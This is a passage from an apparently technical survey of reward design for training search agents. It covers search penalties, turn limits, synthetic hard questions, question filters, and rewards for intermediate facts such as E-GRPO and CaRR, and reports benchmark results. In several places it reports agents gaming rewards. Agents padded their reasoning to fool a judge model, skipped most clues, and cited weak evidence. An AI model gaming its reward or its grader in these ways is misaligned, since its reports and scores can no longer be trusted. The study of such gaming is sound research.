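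*Curriculum-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2025) combines incentives for and against searching. Its method, EVO-RAG, adds up seven rewards at each step. A search earns +1 if it returns any gold document and −1 otherwise. Each step carries a penalty of 1, and each query carries a penalty equal to its highest cosine similarity to an earlier query. After the first 30% of the allowed steps, nearly every search carries an extra penalty. The remaining terms reward correct answers and justified refusals, and penalise backtracking.

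The weights on these terms shift during training from exploration to efficiency, so repeating a successful query is rewarded early and penalized late. At the initial weights, an agent that repeats such a query word for word earns 2.0 for the hit and loses 0.1 for the overlap and 0.02 for the step, for a net reward of 1.88. At the final weights, the same repetition earns 0.5 − 1.2 − 0.1 = −0.8, before the extra penalty for late searches. The weight on a correct answer rises from 0.05 to 1 between the two settings.

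Ji and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with different mixes of these rewards and tested it on HotpotQA:

| Mix | Exact match | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| No added rewards | 53.1% | 8.2 |
| Efficiency-heavy (backtracking penalty, step cost) | 55.4% | 9.0 |
| Exploration-heavy (hit reward, overlap penalty) | 55.0% | 13.4 |
| All seven rewards | 57.6% | 10.4 |

The exploration-heavy mix reportedly maximised recall, but the paper gives no recall figures. The mix took three more steps per question than the full set of rewards and scored 2.6 points lower. This fits the earlier finding that better retrieval doesn't guarantee better answers, but the paper doesn't list the answer reward as part of the mix. Its absence, rather than too much searching, may explain part of the lower accuracy.

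### Turn limits and useless search engines

A limit on turns restricts searching without a charge. Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with limits of 4, 8, 16 and 32 turns. The table gives average exact match, with searches per question in brackets, when the limit was the same in training and testing:

| Turn limit | Search-R1 (outcome only) | GiGPO | IGPO | Tree-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 49.5% (1.72) | 47.2% (1.62) | 49.1% (3.00) | 44.6% (2.07) |
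| 8 | 44.3% (4.00) | 43.4% (1.42) | 45.2% (2.70) | 44.7% (2.01) |
| 16 | 37.9% (2.51) | 45.0% (1.55) | 42.2% (2.96) | 42.7% (1.69) |
| 32 | 43.3% (5.40) | 42.3% (1.41) | 44.9% (2.16) | 44.3% (2.54) |

Three of the four methods did 4 to 6 points worse with a limit of 32 turns than with a limit of 4, and Tree-GRPO did about the same. Zhao and colleagues attribute the drop to unstable training on long rollouts. This seems more likely than over-search, which can't explain the whole drop. GiGPO and IGPO made fewer searches with the higher limit and still lost accuracy, and Search-R1 did worst at 16 turns, not 32.

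Agents also kept the search habits they had learned in training. The outcome-only agent trained with 4 turns still averaged 1.73 searches when allowed 32 turns, and its accuracy didn't change. The agent trained with 32 turns scored only 22.1% when limited to 4, presumably because many rollouts ended before it had answered. A low training limit is sensible for these datasets, where eight searches are nearly always enough according to Zhao and colleagues, but the experiment provides little evidence about questions that need twenty searches.

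The quality of the search engine used in training also affects how an agent learns to search, even if the reward has no term for search calls. *An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents* reports that an agent trained with an engine that returned random noise learned to avoid retrieval. With BM25, the agent searched often but inefficiently, and stronger dense retrievers made learning more stable. In the earlier example, a noise engine would leave accuracy at 0.40 or lower after any number of searches, so not searching would be the right policy. That policy becomes under-search once a developer connects a working engine, and an agent that never searches can't discover that the engine has improved.

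### Waste and verification

A search is waste if the agent would have given the same answer without it and had good reason to be confident. The results of Tang and colleagues for the 7-billion model suggest how much of each dataset's searching was of this kind:

| Dataset | Searches, outcome only → SAAS | Accuracy, outcome only → SAAS |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 2.26 → 0.56 | 73.9% → 74.0% |
| Natural Questions | 2.32 → 0.74 | 48.3% → 47.8% |
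| HotpotQA | 3.02 → 0.96 | 57.6% → 53.6% |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 3.86 → 1.18 | 49.2% → 45.9% |
| MuSiQue | 3.63 → 1.30 | 25.3% → 22.6% |

On TriviaQA, the agent dropped three-quarters of its searches and accuracy stayed the same, so almost all of the dropped searches were unnecessary. On the three multi-hop sets shown, accuracy fell by 3 to 4 points, so the agent must have dropped some searches that it needed. But with Qwen3-4B, SAAS raised accuracy on 2WikiMultiHopQA from 50.2% to 53.3% while cutting searches from 2.89 to 1.79.

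The usual measure of redundancy can't distinguish wasted searches from verification. In their final evaluation, Tang and colleagues count a search as redundant if the model's own answer to the query agrees with the retrieved documents. Suppose an agent is right about a fact 80% of the time and searches to check it. Four in five of these searches count as redundant, but the fifth corrects a mistake. If the whole answer depends on that fact, checking could raise accuracy by up to 20 percentage points, which would easily justify a penalty of 0.05.

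The reward has the same limitation within a group. In the Search-R1 rollout on the perfume question, the third search apparently just checked the answer. Suppose SAAS labels the question "search needed" and all four rollouts with search are correct, three after two searches and one after a third search that checks the answer. The rollout with three searches earns 0.95 and the others earn 1, so its advantage is −1.73, the lowest possible in a group of four.

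Checking an answer gets credit only in groups where it changes the result. In an example from Sun and colleagues, the question is when the people who captured Malakoff, a fort in the Crimean War, came to the region around Philipsburg, on the Caribbean island of Saint Martin. Search-R1 stopped after two searches and gave 1631, when the Dutch founded the town. AnySearch identified these people as the French, found the year 1625 with a third search and confirmed it with a fourth. In a group containing both rollouts, the reward for the correct answer would outweigh any penalty for the third search. But a rollout that gave the same answer without the fourth search would get a higher reward.

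Penalizing search calls when the answer is correct keeps the agent checking its answers only if training includes enough questions where a plausible first answer is wrong. On easy questions, the agent learns that checking never increases its reward, and it may then skip checking on harder ones too.

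## Hard short-answer questions as a stand-in for research tasks

Most of the agents described so far learned from questions that take two to four searches. Research tasks take many more and usually end in a report, which can't be graded by matching it against a reference string. Many developers therefore train on questions that need long research but have a short answer. The outcome reward still works on these questions, and the developers hope what the agent learns about searching will carry over to reports.

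### Hard to find, easy to check

Such questions are modelled on BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions that Wei, Sun and colleagues at OpenAI published in 2025. One question asks for a fictional character who occasionally breaks the fourth wall, got help from selfless ascetics in his backstory, is known for his humour, and had a TV show between the 1960s and 1980s with fewer than 50 episodes. The answer is Plastic Man. Most of the clues fit many characters, so no obvious query finds him. But anyone who has the name can check it against the clues in a few minutes, and a program can grade a response by comparing the name with the stored answer.

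HotpotQA questions usually name a few clear entities to search for. Lu, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *DeepDive*, call the entities in BrowseComp "blurry" and say that human experts need hours to solve a question. In their comparison, GPT-4o answered 0.9% of BrowseComp questions correctly without browsing and 1.9% with it, most open agents scored below 10%, and OpenAI's Deep Research scored 51.5%.

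Small open models have since scored higher. *QUEST* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports 64.6% for a 35-billion-parameter model, and *SearchArt* (Huawei Cloud Post-Training Team, 2026) reports 70.1% for a 27-billion-parameter model. The developers measured these scores themselves, and the agents manage long contexts in different ways, so gaps of a few points mean little.

### Building a question backwards

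Lu and colleagues generate their questions from knowledge graphs, which store facts as links between entities. A program starts at one entity and follows five to nine links. At each step, a language model picks the next entity from those with four to eight outgoing links, because very popular entities make the answer predictable and sparsely linked ones lead to dead ends. The program attaches attributes such as dates and places to every entity on the path, and one attribute of the last entity becomes the answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro then turns the path into a question and obscures the clues, for example by replacing a date with a range.

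Here is a path of five links that starts from the perfume in the earlier examples. (The limit on links would exclude anyone as famous as Britney Spears, but the method is the same.)

| Entity | Attached facts | Clue after rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Curious | fragrance, launched in 2004 | a fragrance from the mid-2000s |
| Britney Spears | singer, born in 1981 | the singer who promoted it |
| McComb, Mississippi | her birthplace | her birthplace |
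| Bo Diddley | guitarist, born there in 1928 | a guitarist born there some 50 years before her |
| Checker Records | his label in the 1950s | a label that brothers ran |
| Leonard Chess | ran it with his younger brother Phil, born in Motal | the oldest brother |

The finished question might read: "A singer promoted a new fragrance in the mid-2000s. A guitarist from her birthplace, born about 50 years before her, recorded in the 1950s for a label run by brothers. Where was the oldest brother born?" The answer is Motal, in what is now Belarus. Some sources spell it Motol. Lu and colleagues use a judge model instead of exact match to allow for such variants.

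Training on these questions works better than training on HotpotQA. Lu and colleagues continued training a 32-billion-parameter agent with reinforcement learning on each dataset separately. On a sample of 266 BrowseComp questions, the agent scored 12.0% with their questions and 9.2% with HotpotQA, a difference of only about seven questions. The gap was wider on BrowseComp-ZH, a Chinese counterpart, at 29.7% against 22.7%. The agent also made slightly more tool calls. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that training mainly on difficult questions led the agent to over-search.

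### Filtering out bad questions

A generated question can be too easy, impossible to answer, or paired with a wrong answer. To remove the easy ones, Lu and colleagues give a model such as GPT-4o basic search tools and four attempts at each question, and discard the question if any attempt succeeds.

A question with a wrong reference answer nearly always passes this test. Suppose 50 of 1,000 questions have a wrong answer, and the model has a 40% chance of solving each of the others per attempt. The filter keeps the 50 bad questions and about 123 of the 950 good ones, since the chance of failing all four attempts is 0.6⁴ ≈ 13%. The share of bad questions therefore rises from 5% to 29%. DeepDive probably starts with few wrong answers because it takes them from a knowledge graph. But the rewriting step can still make a question ambiguous, and the filter would then be more likely to keep it.

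Goel and colleagues aim for medium difficulty instead. To generate the extra questions for S3-R1, they first look for questions that their agent handles badly. The agent answers each one five times, and they rank the questions by

score = mean F1 − variance of F1.

With the sample variance, one answer scoring 1 and four scoring 0 give 0.2 − 0.2 = 0, the same as five failures, so a question can still be selected despite an occasional success. For each of the 10,000 lowest-scoring questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro writes a different question from the same documents. It then answers the new question twice, once from those documents (the "oracle" answer) and once from the top 40 documents that BM25 finds. The new question stays in the training set if the token F1 between the two answers reaches a threshold.

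The second answer shows that a weak search engine can find the evidence. The agent gets at most 25 documents, so it has to search more precisely than the filter did. However, BM25 seems to search for the question as written. If so, the filter also removes questions that an agent could solve by searching for a name it had just found. It would very likely remove the question about Motal, because a page on Leonard Chess shares few words with that question. The agreement between the two answers is also only modest evidence that they are correct, since the same model might misread the evidence both times.

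In *TRACE*, Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026) check the answer more directly. A model writes a question, an answer and a chain of reasoning from a set of related documents. A separate model call then answers the question from the same documents without seeing the original answer. If the two answers don't match, the question is discarded. Another check rejects questions that can be answered from one source or with a trivial query, and questions that don't require all the cited documents. The procedure doesn't test whether a search engine can find the documents, so it complements the filter in S3-R1.

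| Filter | Keeps a question if | Mainly removes | Can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepDive | four attempts with search all fail | easy questions | wrong or ambiguous answers |
| S3-R1 | answers from the source documents and from 40 search results agree | questions beyond the search engine's reach | repeated misreadings |
| TRACE | a second derivation from the same documents agrees | unsupported answers | other valid answers, documents that search can't find |

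### Several valid answers

The question about Motal has a second answer that fits its clues. Beyoncé also promoted a fragrance in 2004. The guitarist Johnny "Guitar" Watson was born in her home city of Houston in 1935, and in the 1950s he recorded for RPM Records, which the Bihari brothers ran. An agent that finds this chain gives a different birthplace and scores 0, even though it satisfies every clue. Deriving the answer a second time wouldn't reveal the fault, because a model given only the pages on Spears, Bo Diddley and the Chess brothers will arrive at Motal again and approve the question.

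Obscuring clues naturally creates this kind of ambiguity. Each clue has to fit several entities, or the question would be easy, but together the clues must fit only one. To confirm that, someone has to search for other entities that fit, as well as check the intended answer.

Lu and colleagues did something closer to this for a second dataset, for which human annotators worked with OpenAI's o3 model. Annotators had o3 attempt each question they wrote and discarded it if o3 answered incorrectly or if several answers seemed plausible. (DeepDive's automatic filter instead keeps only the questions that its model fails.) With the roughly 3,300 resulting questions, the 32-billion-parameter agent reached 22.2% on BrowseComp, compared with 15.3% with the automatic questions. The annotators also imitated BrowseComp's topics and style, so the checking may not explain the whole gain. On SEAL-0, which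 tests whether an agent can choose between conflicting search results, the score fell slightly, from 25.5% to 23.0%.

### Memory and contamination

A model may be able to answer some questions from memory, such as where the Chess brothers came from, without searching. In the comparison by Lu and colleagues, OpenAI's o1 answered 9.9% of BrowseComp correctly without browsing, five times GPT-4o's score with browsing. On BrowseComp-ZH, a version of DeepSeek-R1 without browsing scored 28.7%, close to the 29.7% that DeepDive-32B scored with browsing. It makes more sense to compare an agent with its own base model. DeepDive-32B's base model, QwQ-32B, scored 13.5% on BrowseComp-ZH without browsing, so more than half of DeepDive-32B's score seems to come from searching and training.

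The SearchArt team tries to prevent this by starting from obscure entities with few links in Wikipedia-based graphs. These often have equally obscure neighbours, which would make for short chains, so the program takes random walks from each candidate and favours those that lead into richly connected regions. An agent then searches the web to add facts missing from the original graph. A baseline model attempts each question first from memory and then with tools, before a stronger agent attempts it. The baseline's two attempts separate questions it remembers from those that are merely easy to look up, and the stronger agent can show that the remaining ones are solvable.

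Contamination is a related worry, because a high score no longer shows skill if test questions or their answers have entered the training data. Lu and colleagues looked for runs of ten tokens that occur in both their training questions and BrowseComp. The contamination rate was 2.6% for the automatic questions and 3.4% for the annotators' questions, and in both cases over 97% of the BrowseComp questions had less than a fifth of their tokens in such runs. This makes copying very unlikely. But the check wouldn't detect a training question about the same entities in different words, and it doesn't cover answers posted online, which an agent with live web access could find.

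### Shortcuts through the last few clues

An agent can also reach Motal while ignoring most of the question. "A label that brothers ran" in the 1950s might suggest Chess Records, and one search for Leonard Chess's birthplace then gives the answer. The outcome reward gives this rollout the same credit as one that identified the singer, the town and the guitarist. In DeepDive's design, the answer is a fact about the last entity on the path, so the last clues are the most useful for this shortcut.

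Examples from TRACE suggest that filters don't remove all of these questions. Tao and colleagues score each turn by how much it closes the gap between a frozen model's predictions and the correct answer. One multi-stage question about Canadian airlines asks which of two companies won an employer award, so a guess has an even chance of being right. The agent pasted the whole question into the search engine, and the first results page listed the correct company, Air Georgian. That search earned 90% of the total credit. In another example, about makers of outdoor gear, the first search earned 99%. Tao and colleagues chose these examples to illustrate their scoring, so they don't show how common the problem is. Another of their examples needed six tool calls before the answer appeared.

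In *Chaining the Evidence*, Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter model on such questions from DeepDive, using GRPO with only an outcome reward. The model had already learned to imitate recorded rollouts. On BrowseComp questions with about ten clues each, the number of clues that the agent supported with cited pages fell from 6.2 to 5.3. The number of tool calls also eventually declined during training. In the rollouts they inspected, the agent tended to settle on an answer from the last few clues without checking the others.

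The shortcuts worked within the context length used in training, 64,000 tokens, where reinforcement learning raised the BrowseComp score from 12.2% to 16.0%. With twice that context, the agent trained with reinforcement learning scored 18.9%, lower than the 20.5% scored by the agent trained only by imitation. Reinforcement learning had apparently taught the agent to answer quickly, so it made poor use of the extra context.

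### Do better searchers write better reports?

Despite these faults, Zhang and colleagues consider synthetic short-answer questions "an effective proxy for open-ended deep research tasks", because both require long searches for information. They tested their agents on DeepResearch Bench, which scores reports on four dimensions. The table compares the agents before and after outcome-only reinforcement learning on DeepDive's questions:

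| Dimension | 4B | 30B |
|---|---|---|
| Overall | 33.8 → 34.8 | 37.5 → 39.3 |
| Comprehensiveness | 29.6 → 31.3 | 34.3 → 36.1 |
| Insight | 24.2 → 26.8 | 28.9 → 31.7 |
| Instruction following | 44.1 → 43.8 | 46.8 → 47.7 |
| Readability | 41.0 → 41.6 | 43.2 → 44.9 |

The agents were never rewarded for writing reports, so any gain in report quality is transfer. Insight and comprehensiveness improved the most, which makes sense if the agents had become better at finding material. But the overall gains are small, at 1.0 and 1.8 points, and the paper doesn't report how much results varied across training runs. Readability also rose by 1.7 points for the larger model, and it isn't obvious why searching for obscure facts would make reports more readable.

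Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *DR Tulu*, take the opposite view. They ran several open agents, whose developers had trained them mainly on short-answer questions, on four report benchmarks. One of these, ScholarQA-CS2, asks for reviews of scientific literature and gives credit for citations. The others are HealthBench, ResearchQA and DeepResearch Bench. DR Tulu itself, an 8-billion-parameter agent, first imitated GPT-5 on a mixture of short and long tasks and then trained with checklist rewards on reports alone. The last column is an average of the published scores without ScholarQA-CS2:

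| Agent | All four | Without ScholarQA-CS2 |
|---|---|---|
| ASearcher-Web-7B | 10.3 | 4.7 |
| Search-R1-7B | 14.9 | 12.4 |
| WebThinker-32B | 28.9 | 27.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, plain RAG, no agent training | 36.5 | 35.3 |
| WebExplorer-8B | 44.4 | 45.1 |
| Tongyi DeepResearch-30B | 50.0 | 51.2 |
| WebThinker-32B in report mode | 50.2 | 51.4 |
| DR Tulu-8B, imitation only | 53.9 | 48.5 |
| DR Tulu-8B | 65.6 | 58.0 |

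Three agents trained to search scored near the bottom of the table, below a model with no agent training whose software fetched documents only once. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of short-answer training, because they started from different base models and none of the short-answer agents had been taught to write reports or add citations. Their citation scores on ScholarQA-CS2 were therefore 0. Without that benchmark, DR Tulu's lead over Tongyi DeepResearch shrinks from 15.6 points to 6.8, and the version of DR Tulu trained only to imitate GPT-5 falls behind Tongyi.

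WebThinker gives the best indication of what these agents lack. It averaged 28.9 in its normal mode and 50.2 in report mode, where a fixed procedure organises the writing. Changing how the agent runs raised the score by 21 points, so much of the original deficit must have been in producing a report rather than in knowing how to search. This supports short-answer training as a way to teach search, but it also means that such training leaves out a large part of the task.

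An experiment on DR Tulu's imitation stage avoids the problem of different base models. Shao and colleagues trained the same model on the full mixture, on only its short-answer examples, or on only its report examples. Removing the report examples substantially lowered scores on all the report benchmarks. Removing the short-answer examples hardly changed those scores but made the model noticeably worse on short-answer tests such as 2WikiMultiHopQA. Shao and colleagues conclude that short-answer examples alone don't transfer reliably to reports.

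The amount of data is unlikely to explain this, because 5% of the full mixture, about 800 rollouts, already produced large gains on reports. But the experiment tested imitation, and an agent that imitates short answers learns to stop after giving one. Reinforcement learning on short answers may do less harm to a model that can already write, as Zhang and colleagues' agents could to some extent.

Training on reports also helped with short answers. During reinforcement learning, DR Tulu worked only on reports, yet its average accuracy on three short-answer tests rose from 58.0% to 61.3%:

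| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 75.5% | 75.9% |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 66.5% | 68.9% |
| WebWalkerQA | 31.9% | 39.0% |

Most of the gain came from WebWalkerQA, the hardest of the three tests for DR Tulu. The earlier imitation stage had included short-answer questions, so the later training could improve the agent's searching without first teaching it to answer briefly. An agent trained on short answers that has never written a report would still have to learn how to write one. None of the three tests is as hard as BrowseComp, so the result doesn't show that training on reports could replace training on very hard questions.

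### Mixing short answers with reports

Xie and colleagues argue against relying on questions with a single answer because such questions train an agent to locate a fact, while many research tasks require it to combine sources that may disagree. They also argue that a right-or-wrong reward contains little information. On hard questions it often contains none, because every rollout in the group fails. If an agent solves a question 5% of the time and 16 rollouts are sampled per question, as Lu and colleagues do, every rollout fails in 44% of groups (0.95¹⁶).

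QUEST therefore pairs each of its 8,000 synthetic tasks with a rubric tree, which breaks the task into requirements and then into conditions that a program or judge can check. Suppose the task is to find three museums near Paris that open on Mondays, with a ticket price and a source for each. The tree has a branch for each museum, with separate conditions for the opening day, the price and the source. An agent that gets two museums right and omits the third's price earns most of the credit. Any three suitable museums are accepted, which solves the problem of several valid answers, at least where the task explicitly allows them.

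For open-ended reports, the tree's main branches are the four dimensions of DeepResearch Bench. A judge scores the agent's report and a reference report side by side, and the result is

score = agent's total / (agent's total + reference's total).

A report as good as the reference scores 0.5. Xie and colleagues use a report as an example for imitation only if it scores at least 0.475, which means its total is at least 90% of the reference's.

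*SearchArt* mixes three kinds of task. The search questions come from the graphs of obscure entities. For the research tasks, the pipeline works backwards, as DeepDive does, but from a whole document, first identifying a high-quality answer and then generating a question for it. For the third kind, the team deployed a search agent for users, had people filter the results, and generated further questions in the same style.

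Both teams do well on both kinds of benchmark:

| Agent | BrowseComp | DeepResearch Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 43.4% | 40.5 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 51.5% | 46.5 |
| QUEST-35B | 64.6% | 48.2 |
| SearchArt-27B | 70.1% | 52.6 |

The agents rank in the same order in both columns, as we would expect if good reports depended largely on search skill. But the order no longer holds if we add a 30-billion-parameter model that Zhang and colleagues trained with extra credit for intermediate facts. It scored only 24.8% on BrowseComp, yet beat Tongyi on DeepResearch Bench with 42.0. SearchArt also writes its reports with a separate planner and a writer that drafts chapters in parallel, and WebThinker's report mode showed how much such a procedure can add to a report's score.

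We can't tell from these scores how much the mixture of tasks contributed, because QUEST and SearchArt also differ from older agents in their base models, training stages and handling of long contexts. To find out, someone would have to train three copies of one model for the same time, one on hard short answers, one on reports and one on a mixture, and have all three write their reports with the same procedure. I'd guess the mixture would win, mainly because each kind of example was needed for its own kind of test in DR Tulu's imitation experiment.

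## Credit for the intermediate facts of a hard question

An outcome reward can't distinguish rollouts that took a shortcut to "Motal" from rollouts that followed every clue, or nearly correct attempts from complete failures. The program that generated the question built it from the facts that separate these rollouts, so a reward can credit those facts directly, whichever page they came from. This avoids the problem of useful pages missing from the gold list.

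Methods differ in which rollouts get credit for intermediate facts. E-GRPO gives it to rollouts with wrong answers, CaRR gives it to rollouts with right answers, and EG-GRPO gives it to individual turns in both.

### Entities named in a wrong answer

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), a different team from the Zhao and colleagues of earlier sections, introduced E-GRPO in *Repurposing Synthetic Data for Fine-grained Search Agent Supervision*. They ran WebSailor-7B eight times on each of a sample of synthetic questions and counted how many of the question's hidden entities appeared in the agent's reasoning. Correct rollouts named more of these entities on average than wrong ones on 1,939 questions, and fewer on 487. Many wrong rollouts named most of the entities but failed at the end, and the outcome reward gives these near misses no credit.

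The match rate is the share of the question's entities that the agent names in its reasoning. The reward is

- 1 for a right answer,
- α × (match rate / highest match rate in the group) for a wrong answer,
- 0 for a rollout with a formatting error or one that runs out of tokens or tool calls.

The weight α is 0.3. If the best rollout on the Motal question names four of the six entities on the path and one with a wrong answer names two, the wrong one has half the best match rate and earns 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. Because each match rate is divided by the group's best, an entity that no rollout can find doesn't change the reward, since it lowers every rollout's match rate in the same proportion.

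The matching program searches only the agent's own reasoning, because entities often appeared in search results that the agent then ignored. It also looks for each entity's exact name. When a judge model did the matching in preliminary experiments, the agent learned to pad its reasoning with relevant-sounding phrases, and the judge gave credit for entities the agent had never found. A later version that accepted five to ten spellings of each name scored at most 0.7 points higher on any benchmark.

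Exact matching is harder to exploit, but an agent can name an entity without establishing anything about it. In one example from Zhao and colleagues, the question describes a polar explorer, Karl Weyprecht, and the listed entities are his ship, the International Polar Year and the Founder's Medal of the Royal Geographical Society. An agent trained with ordinary GRPO answered "Julius von Payer", Weyprecht's co-leader. Its reasoning named the ship and mentioned the Founder's Medal as one of two medals that Payer might have won. Under E-GRPO, this rollout would have a match rate of 2/3 and could earn 0.2, with half of that reward coming from the guess about Payer's medal.

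Zhao and colleagues trained models of 7 and 30 billion parameters on about 1,000 questions each. The table compares GRPO with E-GRPO on BrowseComp, its Chinese counterpart and two other sets of hard search questions. The three-attempt columns count a question as solved if any of the three is right.

| Benchmark | 7B, one attempt | 7B, three attempts | 30B, one attempt | 30B, three attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
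| BrowseComp | 6.3 → 9.3 | 11.7 → 16.1 | 12.3 → 12.9 | 18.9 → 21.0 |
| BrowseComp-ZH | 17.5 → 18.1 | 31.5 → 32.1 | 25.7 → 26.4 | 38.8 → 41.2 |
| GAIA | 33.0 → 36.9 | 44.7 → 51.5 | 47.6 → 48.5 | 62.1 → 65.1 |
| xbench-DeepSearch | 40.7 → 42.0 | 56.0 → 59.0 | 45.3 → 46.7 | 65.0 → 66.0 |

Every comparison favours E-GRPO. A separate 7-billion-parameter model, trained on a local copy of Wikipedia, also gained an average of 2.8 points across seven easier datasets. The gains with three attempts are mostly larger than those with one, which fits the idea that credit for near misses helps a model retain alternative approaches. But the 30-billion-parameter model's four gains with one attempt are only 0.6 to 1.4 points, and all come from the same pair of training runs, so they are weaker evidence than four independent results would be.

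Scores peaked when the weight α was 0.3 and fell on most benchmarks at 0.5. Letting α decline to 0 during training made no clear difference.

### CaRR's three checks

Zhao and colleagues worry about good searches that receive no reward. Zhang and colleagues worry about the opposite problem, poor searches that receive the full reward. They found that agents trained on DeepDive's questions settled for the last few clues. Their Citation-aware Rubric Rewards (CaRR) measure how much of the question a response has established.

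Before training, a language model splits each question into single facts, with placeholders for the hidden entities. It needs only the text of the question. The Motal question might give seven facts:

1. The singer promoted the fragrance in the mid-2000s.
2. The singer was born in the town.
3. The guitarist was born in the town.
4. The guitarist was born about 50 years before the singer.
5. The guitarist recorded for the label in the 1950s.
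6. Brothers ran the label, and one of them was the oldest.
7. The oldest brother was born in the place that is the answer.

Suppose the agent's final response names Britney Spears, McComb, Bo Diddley, Checker Records, Leonard Chess and Motal, but not the fragrance. It cites a page for every claim except the one that Diddley recorded for Checker.

The judge first checks whether the response names every entity in a fact. Fact 1 fails because the response doesn't name the fragrance, which leaves six facts. The judge doesn't yet compare the names with the intended ones.

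The second check is whether the cited pages support the fact. The judge sees only text that the agent retrieved from at most 20 of those pages, so the agent can't gain by citing everything it found. Fact 5 fails this check, which leaves five facts.

The third check is whether a chain of supported facts connects each fact to the answer. The program starts from Motal and moves between facts that share an entity. Fact 7 leads to Leonard Chess, and fact 6 leads from him to Checker Records. The chain stops there because only fact 5 connected the label to Diddley. Facts 2, 3 and 4 are true and supported, but nothing in the cited evidence connects them to Motal. So two facts count, and the coverage is 2/7.

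The third check is severe, since the same response would have a coverage of 6/7 if it had included a citation for fact 5. But without the check, an agent could get credit for naming any singer and her birthplace, whether or not they helped it reach the answer.

### Combining coverage with correctness

C-GRPO, the training method that uses CaRR, calculates

R = (1 − α) × O + α × O × C,

where O is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and C is the rollout's coverage divided by the highest coverage in its group. Again α is 0.3. If the best rollout in the group has a coverage of 4/7, the response above has C = 0.5 and earns 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85. With a wrong answer it would earn 0, whatever its coverage.

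A rollout that finds the question's second solution, through Beyoncé, can pass all three checks on all seven facts, but it still earns 0, as it would under an outcome reward. It also affects the other rollouts, because C-GRPO scores the right answers against its high coverage.

Zhang and colleagues trained two models on DeepDive's questions with a context of 64,000 tokens (64k), then tested them at that length and at twice that length. They also trained the same models with GRPO and with their own implementation of E-GRPO. Accuracy on BrowseComp was as follows:

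| Training | 4B, 64k | 4B, 128k | 30B, 64k | 30B, 128k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 7.7% | 14.1% | 12.2% | 20.5% |
| GRPO | 12.9% | 14.7% | 16.0% | 18.9% |
| E-GRPO | 11.5% | 14.5% | 13.1% | 18.5% |
| C-GRPO | 13.9% | 17.5% | 17.9% | 24.8% |

At 64k, C-GRPO's lead over GRPO was small. At 128k, the larger model scored 4.3 points above its starting point with C-GRPO and below it with the other two methods. Across all four benchmarks at 128k, C-GRPO beat GRPO by an average of 8.0 points for the smaller model and 6.0 for the larger.

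Tool calls fell at the start of training under both GRPO and C-GRPO, as the agents learned to finish within the limit. They then rose for the rest of training under C-GRPO, presumably because further searches could establish more facts, while under GRPO they rose slightly and then kept falling. On BrowseComp questions with about ten clues each, the C-GRPO agent supported 6.6 clues with cited pages and connected 5.2 of them, or about half of all the clues, to its answer. The GRPO agent supported 5.3 and connected 4.0.

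One training question begins with a charity that funds three health organisations and ends by asking who took over a scenic road in Ontario in the early 1970s. The GRPO agent found the road and answered correctly after 21 rounds. It had treated Ottawa as a possible match for the city in the question, and never identified the charity or the hospital. The C-GRPO agent took 41 rounds, identified the city as Kingston and cited evidence for each clue.

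The pressure to cover every clue can also make an agent lenient with its evidence. In a BrowseComp question about a married pair of spies, one clue is that the husband blew his cover to a group of foreign officers. The C-GRPO agent found a page on which an old acquaintance recognised him, noticed that this didn't quite match the clue, and cited the page anyway. Its answer was right. The judge is fairly reliable, agreeing with human reviewers on 95.1% of 164 facts, but a strict reviewer might not have accepted this evidence.

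The training also carried over to reports. Overall scores on DeepResearch Bench were:

| Training | 4B | 30B |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 33.8 | 37.5 |
| GRPO | 34.8 | 39.3 |
| E-GRPO | 36.6 | 36.1 |
| C-GRPO | 37.5 | 42.0 |

For the larger model, C-GRPO's biggest advantages over GRPO were in insight (35.9 against 31.7) and comprehensiveness (39.8 against 36.1). Learning to explain and cite each step of its reasoning gives an agent practice in a small part of report writing, so part of the gain may come from the format of its answers rather than from its searches.

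### Removing the checks

Zhang and colleagues tested parts of the design on the smaller model at 128k:

| Reward | BrowseComp | Average of four benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| C-GRPO | 17.5% | 36.6% |
| Without the entity check | 16.5% | 34.3% |
| Without the connectivity check | 15.1% | 31.9% |
| Coverage paid to all rollouts | 13.3% | 27.1% |
| GRPO | 14.7% | 28.7% |

Without the connectivity check, the agent learned to find entities that fit a single clue but had nothing to do with its answer. Dropping the check removed most of the gain on BrowseComp, though less than two-thirds of the gain on average. The weight α also mattered. The BrowseComp score was 13.0% with α at 0.1, below GRPO's score, and 17.0% with α at 0.5.

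The most damaging change was to give the coverage reward to wrong answers too. The agent then did worse than with no coverage reward, and worse than its 30.3% average before reinforcement learning.

### Wrong answers, right answers or both

Under GRPO, each rule fails to give a training signal for a different kind of group. The table shows the advantages for groups of four under the three rules, with α = 0.3 and, for simplicity, the same measure of coverage throughout. The rule that credits every rollout for coverage is 0.7 × O + 0.3 × C.

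| Group | Coverage C | Pay wrong answers | Pay right answers | Pay all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All wrong | 1, 0.5, 0, 0 | +1.51, +0.30, −0.90, −0.90 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | +1.51, +0.30, −0.90, −0.90 |
| All right | 1, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | +1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 | +1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |
| Two right, two wrong | 1, 0.5; 0.75, 0 | +0.98, +0.98; −0.73, −1.23 | +1.15, +0.83; −0.99, −0.99 | +1.15, +0.79; −0.70, −1.24 |

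Rewarding only correct answers provides no training signal in the first group, which is a serious loss on hard questions, where such groups are common. In the second group, C-GRPO makes three correct rollouts less likely because they were less thorough than the fourth. This is intended when the three took shortcuts, but it would also penalise a brief answer to a question that needed no more.

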